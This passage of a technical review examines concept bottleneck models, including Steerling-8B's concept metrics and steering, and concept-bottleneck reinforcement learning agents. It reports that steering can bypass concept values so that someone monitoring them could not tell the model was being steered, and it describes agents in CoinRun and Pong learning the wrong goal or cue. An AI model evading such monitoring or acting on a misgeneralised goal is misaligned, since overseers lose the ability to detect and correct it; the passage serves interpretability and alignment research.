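Even without the residual, the known concepts could encode far more than their names describe. There are 33,732 known concept vectors, and the hidden state has only 4,096 dimensions. If the vectors span all 4,096 dimensions and their weights can take any value, a weighted sum of them can reproduce any hidden state.

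Steerling-8B's weights lie between 0 and 1, and only 32 of them count at any token, which narrows the range a good deal. But there are about $2^{364}$ ways to choose 32 concepts from 33,732, so the choice alone could carry about 364 bits, even if every active concept had the same value. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of about 100,000 takes only 17 bits.

The unknown concepts are more numerous, but Guide Labs compressed their vectors, which limits them to 256 of the 4,096 dimensions. Neither limit stops the model from encoding the next word in a pattern of concept values that makes no sense to a reader. The concept loss discourages such patterns by penalising concepts that are active where the Atlas labels mark them as absent.

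### A wrong description with correct arithmetic

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a concept has two components: a variable that the model computes with, and a "semantic card" that tells people what the variable means. The card holds a short label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. The report then sets five conditions for an interpretable model:

- The variable takes part in computing the output.
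- The explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the variable.
- The change is of a kind that the model met in training.
- The card describes the variable accurately.
- The concepts account for at least a stated share of the prediction.

Guide Labs calls the first three conditions causal faithfulness and the last two semantic faithfulness. It treats leakage as a failure of the fourth condition. If the variable for "sports" also encodes gender, the effect of changing it can still be calculated correctly from the model's arithmetic, and the only error is that the card leaves out gender.

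The distinction is sound, and it also applies to the model that sorted ducks from gulls by "has feathers". Anyone who knew the model's cut-off could predict exactly what an edit would do. But people choose edits by reading the labels. Someone who turns down "sports" in Guide Labs' example might also change the gender of the people in the text, and they couldn't tell that from the label. Correct arithmetic is enough to trace a prediction to a variable, but people also need correct labels to control the model.

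### Four metrics

Guide Labs uses four metrics to check whether the module works as intended. None compares what a concept's value reveals with what the true concept would reveal, so none measures leakage the way the scores by Parisini and colleagues do.

**Concept loss** is the training loss for the known concepts, computed on held-out text:

$$L_{\text{concept}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\Big[y_c \log k_c^{\text{chunk}} + (1-y_c)\log\big(1-k_c^{\text{chunk}}\big)\Big]$$

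Here $y_c$ is 1 if Atlas assigned concept $c$ to the chunk and 0 otherwise, and $k_c^{\text{chunk}}$ is the model's probability that the chunk contains $c$. Nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk, so a model can get a low loss by giving almost every concept a probability near 0. Steerling-8B's loss of 0.002 therefore doesn't by itself show that it detects concepts well.

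When Guide Labs checked its labelling model, held-out chunks received about 8.3 concepts each. If the validation text is labelled similarly, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8.3 in 33,732, would score about 0.0023. Rounded as Guide Labs reports it, Steerling-8B's score is no better. Steerling-8B may still detect concepts well, since it could rank the right ones at the top while giving poorly calibrated probabilities. It would be more useful to know how many of its strongest concepts appear among the Atlas labels.

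**Concept independence loss** measures the overlap between the known and unknown parts:

$$L_{\text{indep}} = \frac{\lVert \Psi^\top \Phi \rVert_F^2}{d^2\,(|\mathcal{M}|-1)}$$

Each row of $\Phi$ is the known part at one masked token, and each row of $\Psi$ is the unknown part, both with their averages subtracted. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of masked tokens, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. A lower score means less linear correlation.

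The two parts can share information that a linear test misses but the final layer can still use, such as a topic encoded in whether two values match, although Guide Labs argues that a linear test is the right one because the final layer is linear. The score also depends on the size of the vectors. Doubling the unknown part quadruples the score, even though the two parts share no more information than before. The score doesn't cover the residual, which may hold the same information as a known concept.

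**Concept contribution** measures how much of a token's logit comes from the concepts. With $W_y$ as the final layer's weights for token $y$, it is the average over many predictions of

$$\frac{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

Steerling-8B's base model scores 0.876. The formula counts both named and unknown concepts as explained, so we can't tell from this score how much of the model's predictions the named concepts alone explain.

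An experiment on a smaller model suggests that the unknown concepts strongly influence the contribution score. When Guide Labs compressed the unknown concepts' vectors, the score dropped from about 0.90 to 0.80, although the list of known concepts stayed the same. In the version with no residual, the score was 1.0 by construction and would have been 1.0 even if every known concept had been useless.

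The absolute values in the formula cause another problem. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a logit, the unknown concepts subtract 5 and the residual adds 1. The concepts cancel out, leaving only the residual's 1, but the formula still gives the concepts a share of 10/11, or 91%. A concept can also make a large contribution without affecting the choice of word. If "football" adds 3 to the logit of every token, the probabilities don't change. A better measure would compare a concept's contributions to two competing tokens, such as "goal" and "shares".

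**Known concept alignment** measures whether a concept's vector raises the logits of suitable words. For a random sample of concepts, Guide Labs lists the tokens whose logits the vector raises most. Mistral-Small-3.1 then rates how well these tokens fit the concept's label and description, and the average is 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. Mistral also wrote the Atlas names, so its ratings may be too high. The metric covers only a concept's effect on the output when it is active, so "football" could have perfect alignment and still be active in stories about banking.

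Alignment does give one clue about leakage that the token loss does not show. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Guide Labs compared two schedules for teacher forcing, which replaces the model's concept values with the Atlas labels. One schedule gradually reduced teacher forcing to half the time, and the other phased it out. Both models predicted text equally well, but alignment reached about 3.7 with the first schedule and stalled near 2.6 with the second, so the vectors matched their names much less well once the model relied entirely on its own concept values. For Steerling-8B, Guide Labs never let teacher forcing fall below half during the main run and phased it out only in mid-training. Alignment did not drop then, so vectors that have already learned their meaning seem to keep it.

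### Do the metrics improve with scale?

Guide Labs claims that larger models become easier to understand, because all four metrics improved with training compute in its small models. It fitted two kinds of curve to those models' scores and used the curves to predict the scores of Steerling-8B. One kind used only total compute, and the other used the number of parameters and training tokens separately.

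| Metric | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B, base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

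Guide Labs says that the independence loss turned out better than predicted, but this is true only of the curve based on compute alone. The other curve fitted the small models more closely, and the actual loss was two and a half times what that curve predicted. Instruction training then nearly doubled the loss. Alignment was slightly below both predictions.

The metrics also did not improve steadily as Steerling-8B trained. Contribution rose from 0.62 to 0.85 in the main run, but alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then declined. Independence loss stayed low for most of the run and rose sharply in the last third. Guide Labs blames heavier masking and reduced teacher forcing, which left the known and unknown parts relying on overlapping information. The small models had shown no sign of this.

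The trend in small models is encouraging, but it shows only that four imperfect measures improved over the range tested. In those models, concept loss and independence depended mostly on the number of parameters, while alignment depended mostly on the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed budget therefore can't optimise all four at once.

### What the human raters checked

The human study of the Atlas labels covers a different link in the chain. It used the words most typical of each concept, measured by their lift:

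$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

The lift of word $w$ for concept $c$ is how common $w$ is in chunks labelled with $c$, divided by how common it is overall. If "penalty" makes up 0.2% of the words in football chunks and 0.01% of all words, its lift for football is 20.

Guide Labs sampled 100 concepts from across the library. Raters compared names for 34 of them, including decoys meant to check that raters would not approve just any plausible name. Decoys borrowed from concepts with similar labels averaged 2.72, and decoys from neighbouring entries in the subject classification averaged 2.08. Both scored well below the Atlas names, at 3.98, and names written by people, at 3.50.

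The comparison, if anything, favoured the human names, because the people who wrote them had seen the same words as the raters, while Mistral had named each concept from a sample of its tags. The Atlas names still did better. The evidence for the concepts themselves is more mixed, since the annotators agreed unanimously on whether the words formed a recognisable idea for only 53% of them.

The study did not use Steerling-8B. Its words came from chunks that Atlas had labelled, so it shows that the names suit the labels but leaves open whether the model's value for "football" means football. Raters could test this by reading passages where the value is high but Atlas did not assign the concept. If those passages shared some other property, such as being about men, the value would be leaking information about that property.

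### Adding a direction

To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, a person adds the concept's vector to the hidden state. The program first scales the vector $K_c$ to length 1, which gives a direction $e_c = K_c / \lVert K_c \rVert$. It then adds this direction at every layer from a chosen layer $L_{\text{inj}}$ onwards:

$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} + \gamma\, e_c, \qquad l \ge L_{\text{inj}}$$

It does so only at positions that are still blank, so the push on each position ends once the model has filled it. The strength $\gamma$ differs between concepts because some directions affect the logits more than others. The program sets

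$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_y\, e_c \cdot W_y}$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed target for the largest change to any token's logit. If a direction of length 1 raises its favourite token by 0.5 and $\tau$ is 5, then $\gamma$ is 10. For several concepts at once, the program adds their vectors before scaling the sum.

To suppress a concept, the program adds the direction with a negative sign and also changes the logits:

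$$\ell_v \leftarrow \ell_v - s \cdot \max(0,\; e_c \cdot W_v)$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the suppression. Without the $\max$, the subtraction would raise the logit of every token that the concept normally pushes down. When Guide Labs left it out while suppressing a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the logits of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose.

The amount subtracted from each token is the same in every context, so this step is equivalent to applying a weighted list of discouraged words. The concept vector supplies the list, but anyone could apply such a list to an ordinary language model. The list also doesn't stop the model from expressing the same idea in other words.

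### Why not edit the concept's value?

In the original bottleneck design, a person intervenes by changing a concept's value. In Steerling-8B, the effect of such an edit depends on when the module computes the residual. Suppose "tenancy law" has a value of 0.8 and someone sets it to 0. If the module computes the residual after the edit, $\varepsilon$ grows by $0.8\,K_c$ and the output does not change. If the module computed the residual before the edit and keeps it fixed, the edit removes $0.8\,K_c$ from the final sum, and each token's logit loses exactly the concept's contribution to it.

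Even with the residual fixed, the edit may do little. A value cannot go above 1, so raising it adds at most one copy of $K_c$. The residual, the unknown concepts and related known concepts may all still hold information about tenancy. The edit also comes after the last layer, when the transformer has already finished processing the position. Adding the direction in earlier layers lets later layers respond to it.

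Nguyen described suppression as an edit that removes a concept's contribution at the concept layer. In his example, a tenant's landlord won't return a deposit, and the edit is meant to stop the model from mentioning tenancy law. The method in the later report uses a negative direction and changes the logits, and it does not rely on the concept's value.

This weakens the link between explanation and control. The exact arithmetic applies to an edit at the concept layer, but steering passes through several nonlinear layers before reaching it, so the contributions don't show its full effect. Steering can also bypass the concept's value. Because the three parts always add up to $h$, an added direction reaches the final layer even if the module doesn't detect it. In the pretrained model, the values of about a third of the tested concepts stayed close to zero however strongly Guide Labs steered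 along their directions. Someone monitoring those values could not have told that the model was being steered.

### How well steering works

Guide Labs tested steering on 72 random concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a language model gave the result two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for its fluency and coherence. Guide Labs combined the two average scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. For comparison, Guide Labs put the concept's label and description in the prompt instead of steering.

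| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering works, since the concept almost never appeared without it. Steering produced the concept somewhat more strongly than prompting did, but the text was much worse, and prompting had the better overall score. Guide Labs compared the two only on the pretrained model, which had not learned to follow instructions, so prompting might well do better on the version that has.

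Guide Labs concluded that the pretrained model responded poorly because it had never met an added direction in training. It therefore inserted four short phases of steering practice into mid-training, using about 400 million tokens with a concept label on each relevant token. One loss rewarded the model for giving the added concept a high value. Another rewarded it for choosing typical words:

$$L_{\text{express}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \log \sum_{y \in \mathcal{T}_c} p_t(y)$$

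$\mathcal{I}$ is the set of positions with an added direction, $\mathcal{T}_c$ is the set of tokens with the highest lift for the concept, and $p_t(y)$ is the probability of token $y$ at position $t$.

The practice accounts for only part of the improvement in the table. In a shorter experiment, mid-training without it raised the concept score to 1.208 and the quality score to 0.989. Adding the practice raised them to 1.244 and 1.139, so it mainly improved the quality of the text, and scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. The second loss also trains the model to insert words associated with the concept, and a judge may give credit for those words even if the passage is barely about the subject.

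The averages in the table also hide some failures. If one passage expresses the concept perfectly in gibberish and another is fluent but off topic, their average scores for concept and fluency are both 1, and so is the harmonic mean, yet neither passage is any good. Guide Labs also calculated the harmonic mean for each passage and averaged the results. By that measure the mid-trained model scores 0.963 instead of 1.148, so some passages were strong on one quality but weaker on the other.

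Nguyen had earlier tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. The unsteered text scored much higher for quality than in the later test, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. In both tests, steering strongly affected the topic and somewhat reduced quality.

### Auditing and suppressing harmful answers

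Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies these tools to safety. A person first audits a harmful answer by checking which concepts were active in it and which training documents resemble it. The person then either suppresses those concepts or copies the pattern of concept values from a refusal, such as "I cannot help with that", onto the harmful request.

With both methods, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%. The requests came from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and covered subjects such as weapons and self-harm. Guide Labs says the result beats fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples. But the fine-tuned model was a LLaMA model of similar size, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the methods. The post does not give the number of requests or identify who judged the answers, and it is unclear whether the 29%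 came from combining the two methods or from each one separately.

Copying a refusal pattern is a weak test of whether individual concepts have the right meaning, because it can work as long as the whole pattern reliably produces the words of a refusal. The method also requires someone to decide beforehand which requests are harmful, since the same pattern would presumably make the model refuse harmless ones too. A fair test would include harmless questions about the same subjects, such as how to store fireworks safely, and count how many the model still answers. The 29% rate of harmful answers is also still high.

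The search for training documents finds passages whose meaning is close to the output. Guide Labs presents this as a way to identify the source of a harmful answer, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* says that the method measures similarity and makes no claim about cause. The model might have written the same instructions for a smoke bomb even if the retrieved page had not been in its training data.

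### Steering an ordinary model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites several methods that steer other existing models without prompts, which contradicts its own claim that this is impossible. Some of these methods compare a model's hidden states on texts with and without a property, then add the difference as a direction. Others take directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time.

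Guide Labs' better argument is that these methods have to estimate a direction after training, while Steerling-8B already has one for each concept. Such estimates can be unreliable. Guide Labs cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features, and random versions matched trained ones on some editing tests. A fixed list of concepts also lets a person look up a direction by name without collecting examples.

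However, $K_c$ has a defined role only at the last layer. Adding it to earlier layers assumes that the direction means the same thing there, and the third of concepts that failed to respond suggests that this assumption is often wrong. Steerling-8B then needed extra training to respond better, and developers could train an ordinary model in a similar way with its own estimated directions. To measure how much the built-in vectors help, researchers could steer Steerling-8B with directions estimated from examples. They could also give an ordinary model the same 400 million tokens of steering training.

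Guide Labs based its test on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues. According to its subtitle, even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, so beating a sparse autoencoder may not mean much. Prompting, one of the simplest baselines, had the best overall score in Guide Labs' own comparison.

### Before the last layer

Steerling-8B's transformer has 32 layers, and the concept module reads only the output of the last one. If the model completes "The goalkeeper saved the" with "penalty", the module may show that "football" contributed heavily. It can't show how the transformer arrived at "football", including whether it relied on the sentence's meaning or on a common phrase it had memorized. Guide Labs accepts this limit and says it does not claim to explain every neuron or attention head.

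A separate tool traces the output back to the input. It gradually changes each word's vector from that of the mask token, which stands for a missing word, to that of the real word, and adds up the effect on the output along the way. An ordinary autoregressive model has no natural equivalent of a missing word, but Steerling-8B was trained on masked text throughout, so the tool starts from an input the model has been trained to handle. Training included only the two ends of the path, and not the vectors in between, such as one halfway between the mask and "goalkeeper", although Guide Labs says that the model was trained on every state along it.

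The tool measures the effect of the input on the chosen word, so it doesn't show which path the effect took. For example, it might show that "goalkeeper" mattered most for "penalty". A chain from "goalkeeper" to "football" to "penalty" would be plausible, but the effect could have gone through the residual instead.

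## How is a concept bottleneck built into a reinforcement learning policy?

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards for what it does, but nobody tells it the correct action for each situation. The concept bottleneck goes in the same place as in a classifier. One network, $g$, estimates the concepts from the current state $s$, such as the picture on a game screen. A second network, $f$, turns those estimates into a probability for each possible action. The policy $\pi$ is therefore

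$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

In small games, policies with a concept bottleneck have earned about as much reward as baseline policies, and sometimes more. But only one of the main studies used an ordinary network without a concept layer as a baseline, so the bottleneck's effect on reward is less certain than the scores suggest.

### One decision in a grid world

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, built such a policy for DoorKey, a game on a grid of four by four cells. The agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a green square. Twelve concepts describe the game:

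- the agent's column, row and direction
- the key's column and row
- the door's column and row, and whether it is open
- whether the agent could move right, down, left or up

The network $g$ reads a picture of the grid and picks the most probable value for each concept, so these are hard concepts. The network $f$ has two layers of 64 units and reads only these twelve values.

Suppose the agent is holding the key and facing the closed door. From the picture, $g$ might estimate that the agent is at (2, 2) and facing right, that the door is at (3, 2) and closed, and that the agent can't move right. It gives the key's position as (0, 0), the code for a key that is no longer on the grid. From these values, $f$ gives most of the probability to opening the door. Once the door is open, $g$ estimates all twelve concepts again from the new picture. "Door open" is now "yes", and $f$ favours moving forward.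 In two examples from trained policies, changing only the "door open" value by hand changed the agent's action.

Training also needs a critic, a network that estimates how much reward the agent can still expect. Ye and colleagues give the critic the image features from which $g$ computes the concepts, because the concepts alone might leave out something that affects future reward. The critic never chooses an action, so it adds no side channel to the finished policy, although it influences what $f$ learns.

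### Two problems that classifiers do not have

Training $g$ to completion before $f$, as in the sequential training of classifiers, is risky in reinforcement learning. Koh and colleagues could train on a fixed collection of x-rays, but an agent collects its own training data by acting, and the data change as it improves. At first, a DoorKey agent wanders near its starting point and rarely sees an open door. If researchers used all their labels on those early states, $g$ would learn little about the situations that a skilled agent meets.

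The other problem is the number of labels. Agents often need millions of steps to learn even a small game, and the obvious way to train the concept layer requires labels for the true concepts at every step. If a person took 30 seconds to label each state, labelling 4 million states would take almost four years without a break.

Some concepts also depend on the past. A single picture of a ball doesn't show how fast it is moving, and an agent with a narrow field of view may need to remember where its teammate was. Designers can give $g$ several recent pictures or a memory while $f$ still reads only the current concept values.

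### Training on concepts and reward together

The early studies avoided the labelling problem by using simulated games, where the program that runs the game can supply the true concepts at every step. They then trained the whole policy on a joint loss:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_C$$

Here $L_C$ is the usual concept loss and $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the loss of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of these studies used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than the critic predicted and limits how much the policy can change in one update.

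Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, applied concept bottlenecks to teams of agents in games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. In one game, two agents share a kitchen, put tomatoes in a pot and deliver the soup. The concepts include the agents' positions and directions, what each is holding and how far the soup has cooked. Each agent has its own policy, with no side channel. Grupen intervened on the concepts to find out whether agents were coordinating or working separately.

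With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the concept policies earned about as much reward as PPO without a concept loss. Above 0.75 their reward fell, and at 5 or more it dropped to zero in every environment except the simplest kitchen. The safe range depends on the relative size of the two losses, so it would be different in another game.

Grupen's explanation is that a large concept loss dominates the updates, so the reward has little effect on the policy. The concepts were probably rich enough for the task. In the simplest kitchen, he also trained a version in which the reward could change only $f$, and it earned about as much as the joint version, so an agent there could evidently learn to act on concept values that the reward had not shaped.

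The PPO policies in this comparison had the same architecture as the concept policies, including the narrow layer, and differed only in having no concept loss. The result therefore shows that training the layer's units to match concepts reduced performance little or not at all at low values of $\lambda$. Because both kinds of policy had a narrow layer, the comparison does not measure how much performance the agents lost by passing everything through one.

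### Playing tag with and without a residual

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) used an ordinary network for comparison. Their game is a form of tag in which attackers try to reach a goal and defenders try to tag them or hold them off until time runs out. Only the defenders learn. The attackers sweep along the left or right, or move at random.

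The full list has five kinds of concept:

- whether an attacker is close enough to tag
- which strategy the attackers are following
- which attacker to pursue
- the angle to each attacker
- the distance to each attacker

A memory layer sits before the concept layer, so the network can infer the attackers' strategy from several steps of play.

Some of the models also have a side channel called a residual. Zabounidis and colleagues call models with a residual "soft" and those without one "hard", though these words usually describe the concept values. To keep concept information out of the residual, they apply whitening, which rescales and mixes the values in a batch to remove linear correlations between them. They stopped after two rounds of this calculation because more rounds tended to make training unstable, so some correlation could remain. Whitening also misses nonlinear traces, as does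 the adversary in Sun and colleagues' text generator.

| Defenders' win rate | 2 against 2 | 3 against 3 | 5 against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five kinds of concept, no residual | 83% | 74% | 78% |
| First three kinds, with a residual | 51% | 55% | 32% |
| First three kinds, no residual | 23% | 27% | not reported |
| Ordinary network | 19% | 16% | 31% |

The strict bottleneck with the full list beat the ordinary network by a wide margin at every team size. With the shorter list, the residual roughly doubled the win rate in the two smaller games, which suggests that it supplied some of the missing information. It did so unreliably, however. Across two training runs per model, the standard deviation of the win rate reached 35 percentage points with a residual, compared with at most 4 without one.

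Angle and distance account for nearly all of the benefit. A model with only those two kinds of concept won 80% of the games with two defenders and 72% with three. The ordinary network could have calculated both, since its input already contained every agent's position and orientation, but Zabounidis and colleagues observed that it had learned to drive in circles while constantly trying to tag. The concept labels seem to have helped by teaching the other models which quantities to calculate.

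This makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the bottleneck itself. Zabounidis and colleagues did not test a network that learns to predict the same concepts as an extra task but can ignore them when choosing actions. If such a network won as often as the strict model, the concept labels would explain the improvement.

The same caution applies to their claim that concept models need less experience. All the models trained for 10 million steps, and the strict models learned much better policies. But the strict models also received the true concepts at every step, and the ordinary network did not.

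The advantage disappeared when the researchers moved the policies for two defenders from simulation to small wheeled robots. The strict model won 5 of 20 games and the ordinary network won 7, too few games to tell which was better. Driving in circles worked about as well as before because it didn't depend on what the attackers did. The strict model's concept estimates were often wrong on the real robots, and its win rate rose to 95% when the researchers corrected those estimates.

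### Choosing which states to label

LICORICE, the training method of Ye and colleagues, keeps the strict bottleneck but needs far fewer labels. It alternates between learning concepts and learning to act. In DoorKey it has a budget of 300 labelled states, each with values for all twelve concepts, and spends them in two rounds of 150:

1. The current policy plays the game. The program keeps each state with a probability of 10%, until it has 1,500 candidates. Skipping most states matters because consecutive ones are almost identical.
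2. Five separately trained concept models predict the concepts in each candidate. An annotator labels the 20 states on which the models disagree most. The models then train again with the new labels, and the program repeats this step until it has used up the round's labels.
3. The network $g$ trains on all the labels collected so far.
4. The program freezes $g$, and PPO trains $f$ on the concept values that $g$ produces. The improved policy then collects the candidates for the next round.

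For a concept with separate categories, the disagreement among $N$ models about a state is

$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\tilde{g}_i(s) = c]$$

where $\tilde{g}_i(s)$ is the prediction of model $i$. If three of the five models predict that the door is open and two that it is closed, the score is $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$. If all five agree, it is 0, and a label would probably teach them little. For concepts with continuous values, the score is the variance of the predictions.

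As in sequential training, freezing $g$ keeps the reward from altering the concept values, though $f$ can still adapt to their errors. Freezing $g$ also removes the need to balance the two losses with $\lambda$.

In more complex games, $f$ sometimes failed to unlearn behavior from the early rounds. Ye and colleagues therefore trained a new $f$ from scratch at the end, with a penalty for choosing actions very different from the old policy's. The penalty keeps the agent in the kinds of situations for which labels exist.

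### Results in five games

The researchers tested LICORICE on five games with pictures as input. The games include PixelCartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, DynamicObstacles, where it crosses a three-by-three grid while avoiding two moving balls, and the Atari video games Boxing and Pong. For comparison, the researchers adapted the joint training of Zabounidis and colleagues to a single agent. They also tried three simpler ways to choose which states to label, using the same small number of labels: taking the first states the agent meets, taking states at random moments, or choosing states by disagreement but only at the start.

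| Game | Concepts | States labelled, LICORICE | States labelled, joint training | Reward, LICORICE | Reward, best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 4 | 500 | 4 million | 100% | 36% |
| DoorKey | 12 | 300 | 4 million | 99% | 89% |
| DynamicObstacles | 11 | 300 | 1 million | 99% | 99% |
| Boxing | 8 | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% | 96% |
| Pong | 7 | 5,000 | 10 million | 100% | 98% |

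Joint training earned between 97% and 100% of the reference reward, so LICORICE matched it with roughly 2,000 to 13,000 times fewer labels. LICORICE had a large advantage over the simpler methods only in PixelCartPole and DoorKey. In the other three games, at least one simpler method came within four points of it.

Each part of the method mattered in a different game. When all the labels were collected in one round, the reward in PixelCartPole fell from 100% to 53%. An untrained agent soon lets the pole fall, so early states probably give little information about keeping it nearly upright. In DoorKey, one round was enough for the same reward, but keeping every consecutive state lowered it to 78%. In DynamicObstacles, the average reward fell to 58% without selection by disagreement, and the five training runs varied greatly.

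The labels for these states came from the games' source code or, for Boxing and Pong, from values in the game's memory, rather than from people. The budgets therefore show how many labels a perfect annotator would have to provide. One of the concepts in Pong is the paddle's jerk (the rate at which its acceleration changes), which has 704 possible values. A person could name this quantity but could hardly read its value off the screen.

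A high reward in Pong also didn't require accurate concepts. With 1,000 labels, the agent earned 99% of the reference reward even though 65% of its concept values were wrong. Many of the errors may have been tiny, since a ball position that was off by one counted as wrong. But $f$ may also have learned to use values that no longer represented the concepts they were named after, and the reward alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

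### What "no cost" is measured against

Ye and colleagues conclude that LICORICE reduces labelling without hurting performance. They compare it with a PPO agent that receives the true concepts, so a score of 100% means that LICORICE performed as well by estimating the concepts from images as that agent did by knowing them exactly. They did not report a comparison with an ordinary network that learns directly from the images, which would show how much the bottleneck itself affects performance.

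This hardly matters in Pong, because the game ends when one player has 21 points and the reference agent won by 21, the largest possible margin. In Boxing, scores can reach 100 and the reference agent averaged 86, so a network without a bottleneck might score higher by using something in the picture that the eight concepts leave out.

The concepts in these games are also nearly complete. In DoorKey they describe almost everything that can change, and the green square needs no concept because it is always in the same corner. The Boxing concepts are the positions of both players in two consecutive frames. Few real tasks have such a short and complete list. The choice of concepts can matter a lot, as in the tag game, where the strict model did badly without angles and distances. Ye and colleagues took their concepts as given and describe designing concepts for reinforcement learning as an open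 problem.

### A vision model as the annotator

If a model that understands images could label the states, developers would not need people or access to a game's code. Ye and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. They gave it the pictures and detailed instructions, and ran LICORICE on its answers with the same budgets.

| Game | Average error of GPT-4o's labels | Reward with those labels |
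|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 0.24 (mean squared error) | 6% |
| DoorKey | 30% wrong | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 13% wrong | 88% |
| Boxing | about 80% wrong | 22% |
| Pong | 87% wrong | 13% |

GPT-4o was useful only in the two grid worlds, and even there it made basic mistakes. In DoorKey it was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open, compared with about half the time for guessing. The agent still earned 83% of the reference reward, presumably because $f$ learned to act sensibly on unreliable values.

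In PixelCartPole, speeds were the hardest concepts for GPT-4o to estimate, because it had to infer them from several pictures. Its estimates of the pole's angle were too inaccurate for an agent to balance the pole. Their mean squared error was only 0.01, but that means a typical error of about 0.1 radians, nearly half the maximum tilt of 0.21 radians.

More labels didn't reliably help either. In DynamicObstacles, the reward was 27% with 100 labels from GPT-4o, 93% with 200 and 88% with 300. Ye and colleagues suggest that the concept network may have begun to fit GPT-4o's mistakes.

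Vision models have improved since GPT-4o, so these results show only what one 2024 model could do. The model most often mislabeled exact pixel positions and speeds, which an object-tracking program might supply more cheaply than any language model.

### Adapting to a sudden change

Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, instead used concepts to protect knowledge that an agent will need again, which training on a new task can overwrite. In his example, a drone has learned to follow cars along roads. If its operators retrain it to follow other drones, it may lose what it knew about roads and have to relearn it for a later job. Balloch proposed giving each concept its own place in the network, so that training can change the concepts that need changing and leave the others alone.

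One design, based on the existing agent DreamerV3, puts the bottleneck in the agent's world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. The policy can practise on these predictions instead of acting in the environment. The concept layer follows the image generators of Ismail and colleagues, with a vector for each named concept, one residual vector for everything else and an orthogonality loss to keep them apart. The policy reads the residual as well as the concept vectors, so its actions do not depend on the named concepts alone.

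The agent controlled a simulated robot arm that picked up an object and put it somewhere else. The concepts mostly recorded which objects were in the scene, such as a bowl or a cup. The world model was first trained on 50 recorded demonstrations of each of 90 tasks, and on some random movements. The agent then learned one new task and had to adapt to a changed version of it.

After the first stage, the model predicted the concepts with an average accuracy of 91.9%. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often each object appeared, because always answering "absent" is usually right for a rare object.

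Balloch compared the full design with two versions that had the same layer but no concept labels, one with the orthogonality loss and one without it. The full design adapted more efficiently when the arm had to grasp a different object, or when another object blocked or cleared its path. All three adapted about equally well when only the object's location or the arm's starting position changed. This makes sense because the concepts recorded whether objects were present, not where they were. The vectors for the named concepts also changed least during adaptation in the full design.

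These comparisons support using concept labels within this architecture, but they do not show that a concept bottleneck helps an agent adapt better than an ordinary world model does. Balloch trained DreamerV3 as a baseline but left it out of the adaptation comparison because it has no separate concept vectors to track. He could still have compared its reward after each change with the others', since that requires no concepts.

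## Can a concept bottleneck show that an agent has learned the wrong goal?

An agent can earn a high score for reasons its designers did not intend. In CoinRun, a platform game, researchers trained agents to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents ignored it and headed for the end of the level. The training score could not have revealed that the agents had learned the wrong goal, because going to the end of the level also got them the coin. A concept bottleneck might reveal it, if people can read which concepts an agent acts on.

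Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that their agents, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), had learned to watch the opponent more than the ball in the video game Pong. The agents had learned a wrong cue rather than a wrong goal, since they were still trying to win points. In two other games, the problem was the reward, and most of the improvement probably came from changing it.

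### From objects to relations to a tree

The right move in a game often depends on how two objects relate to each other, such as how far a skier is from a flag. SCoBots therefore have two concept layers, one for objects and one for relations:

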